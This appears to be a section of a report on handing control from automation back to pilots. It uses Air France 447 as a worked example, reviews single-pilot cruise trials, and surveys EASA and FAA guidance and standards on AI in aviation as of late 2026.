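| Seconds after disconnect | What happened | With the machine holding steady |
|---|---|---|
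| 0 to 2 | Alarm; aircraft rolls to 8.4 degrees | Alarm; machine corrects the roll |
| 2 to 10 | Pilot pulls the nose up to 11 degrees | Pitch stays near its cruise value |
| 11 | Monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds | Crew can start diagnosing with nothing to fly |
| 31 | Left speed display recovers; aircraft about 50 knots slower | Left speed display recovers; aircraft near its original speed |
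| 46 | Long stall warning begins | Machine still holding |
| 60 | Aircraft climbing and stalling | Pilot takes over in level cruise |

In experiments, a startling noise impaired people's thinking for up to about 30 seconds. On that basis, the crew had as little as 16 seconds of clear thinking before the long stall warning, and the pilot flying spent that time controlling an aircraft that responded in an unfamiliar way. A 60-second hold would have given the crew at least 30 seconds to think clearly without having to fly. Even if the pilot flying had then taken over and made the same mistakes, the long warning would not have started until about 106 seconds after the alarm.

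The machine's task would probably have been easy, judging by the BEA's simulation of the flight without the pilot's inputs.

The calculation also assumes that the thrust was about right. If thrust fell short of what level flight needed by 1% of the aircraft's weight, an aircraft holding height would lose about 11 knots in a minute, out of a margin of some 40 knots before the stall warning. In the longest of the earlier airspeed failures, which lasted 200 seconds, it would lose 38 knots. Holding pitch instead would let the aircraft descend slightly, which limits the loss of speed, so pitch is safer to hold when the speed is unknown.

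The machine would also have needed valid attitude data and turbulence it could handle. The most doubtful assumption is that the crew would have left it in control, since their memory procedure included turning off the autopilot and the display would still have shown a false loss of height. An extra minute gives a crew time to work out what has failed, but they may still get it wrong.

### Who is there to take over?

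Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed having one pilot fly the cruise alone on long-haul flights while the other sleeps. Zon and Roelen studied this arrangement with a planned solo period of up to two and a half hours.

A pilot flying alone while the other rests may be in poor condition to take back control. In one simulator study, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during these solo periods, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. If the autopilot disconnects, the pilot flying alone has to respond immediately, with nobody to check their actions. One pilot in the A350 trials chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.

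The resting pilot may not be much help at first, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure kept the returning pilot out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants had difficulty following it, especially when that pilot was the captain. On Air France 447, the aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned to the cockpit, 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

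The trials probably understate the problem. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar and had no chance to sleep (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*), and researchers brought them back about two minutes after the call. In another experiment, crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

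A system also needs to detect whether the pilot at the controls can still fly. In a simulation of subtle incapacitation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as reliably as another pilot.

In single-pilot cruise, the system may therefore have to delay handback much longer than the 60 seconds imagined for Air France 447. If handback requires a fully alert second pilot, the system must be able to fly safely for up to 35 minutes after the fault. For this reason, Zon and Roelen treat an autopilot that still works after a system failure as a precondition for these flights.

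EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. It now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights first. The European pilots' association, ECA, had already objected that the plans would take highly qualified safety professionals off the flight deck.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

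EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels:

- **Level 0:** AI gathers and analyses information, without dealing directly with a user or feeding into decisions.
- **Level 1:** AI helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- **Level 2:** AI and people work together, and the AI can act automatically under human oversight.
- **Level 3:** AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

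A learned autopilot that relies on pilots to supervise it would probably be Level 2, while one that never needs them to take over would be closer to Level 3.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025). EASA's own summary from September 2026 lists only the first proposal. In June 2026 EASA also released new draft guidance covering Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

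For handbacks, EASA asks for a "clear and workable human role", including training, alerts, recovery, and the ability to override the system. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic when something goes wrong. These are the right questions, but the summary gives no minimum warning time and no test of what a pilot should understand.

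The FAA has been less specific about timing. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which appears to be the latest version, sets no dates for adopting AI, whereas EASA's roadmap puts fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement telling companies to disclose their use of AI early in development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

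Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but there was no sign of a published standard by early December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the end of 2026 as the target for a companion report on human factors, the one most relevant to handbacks. Another companion report, on reinforcement learning, was due in mid-2027.
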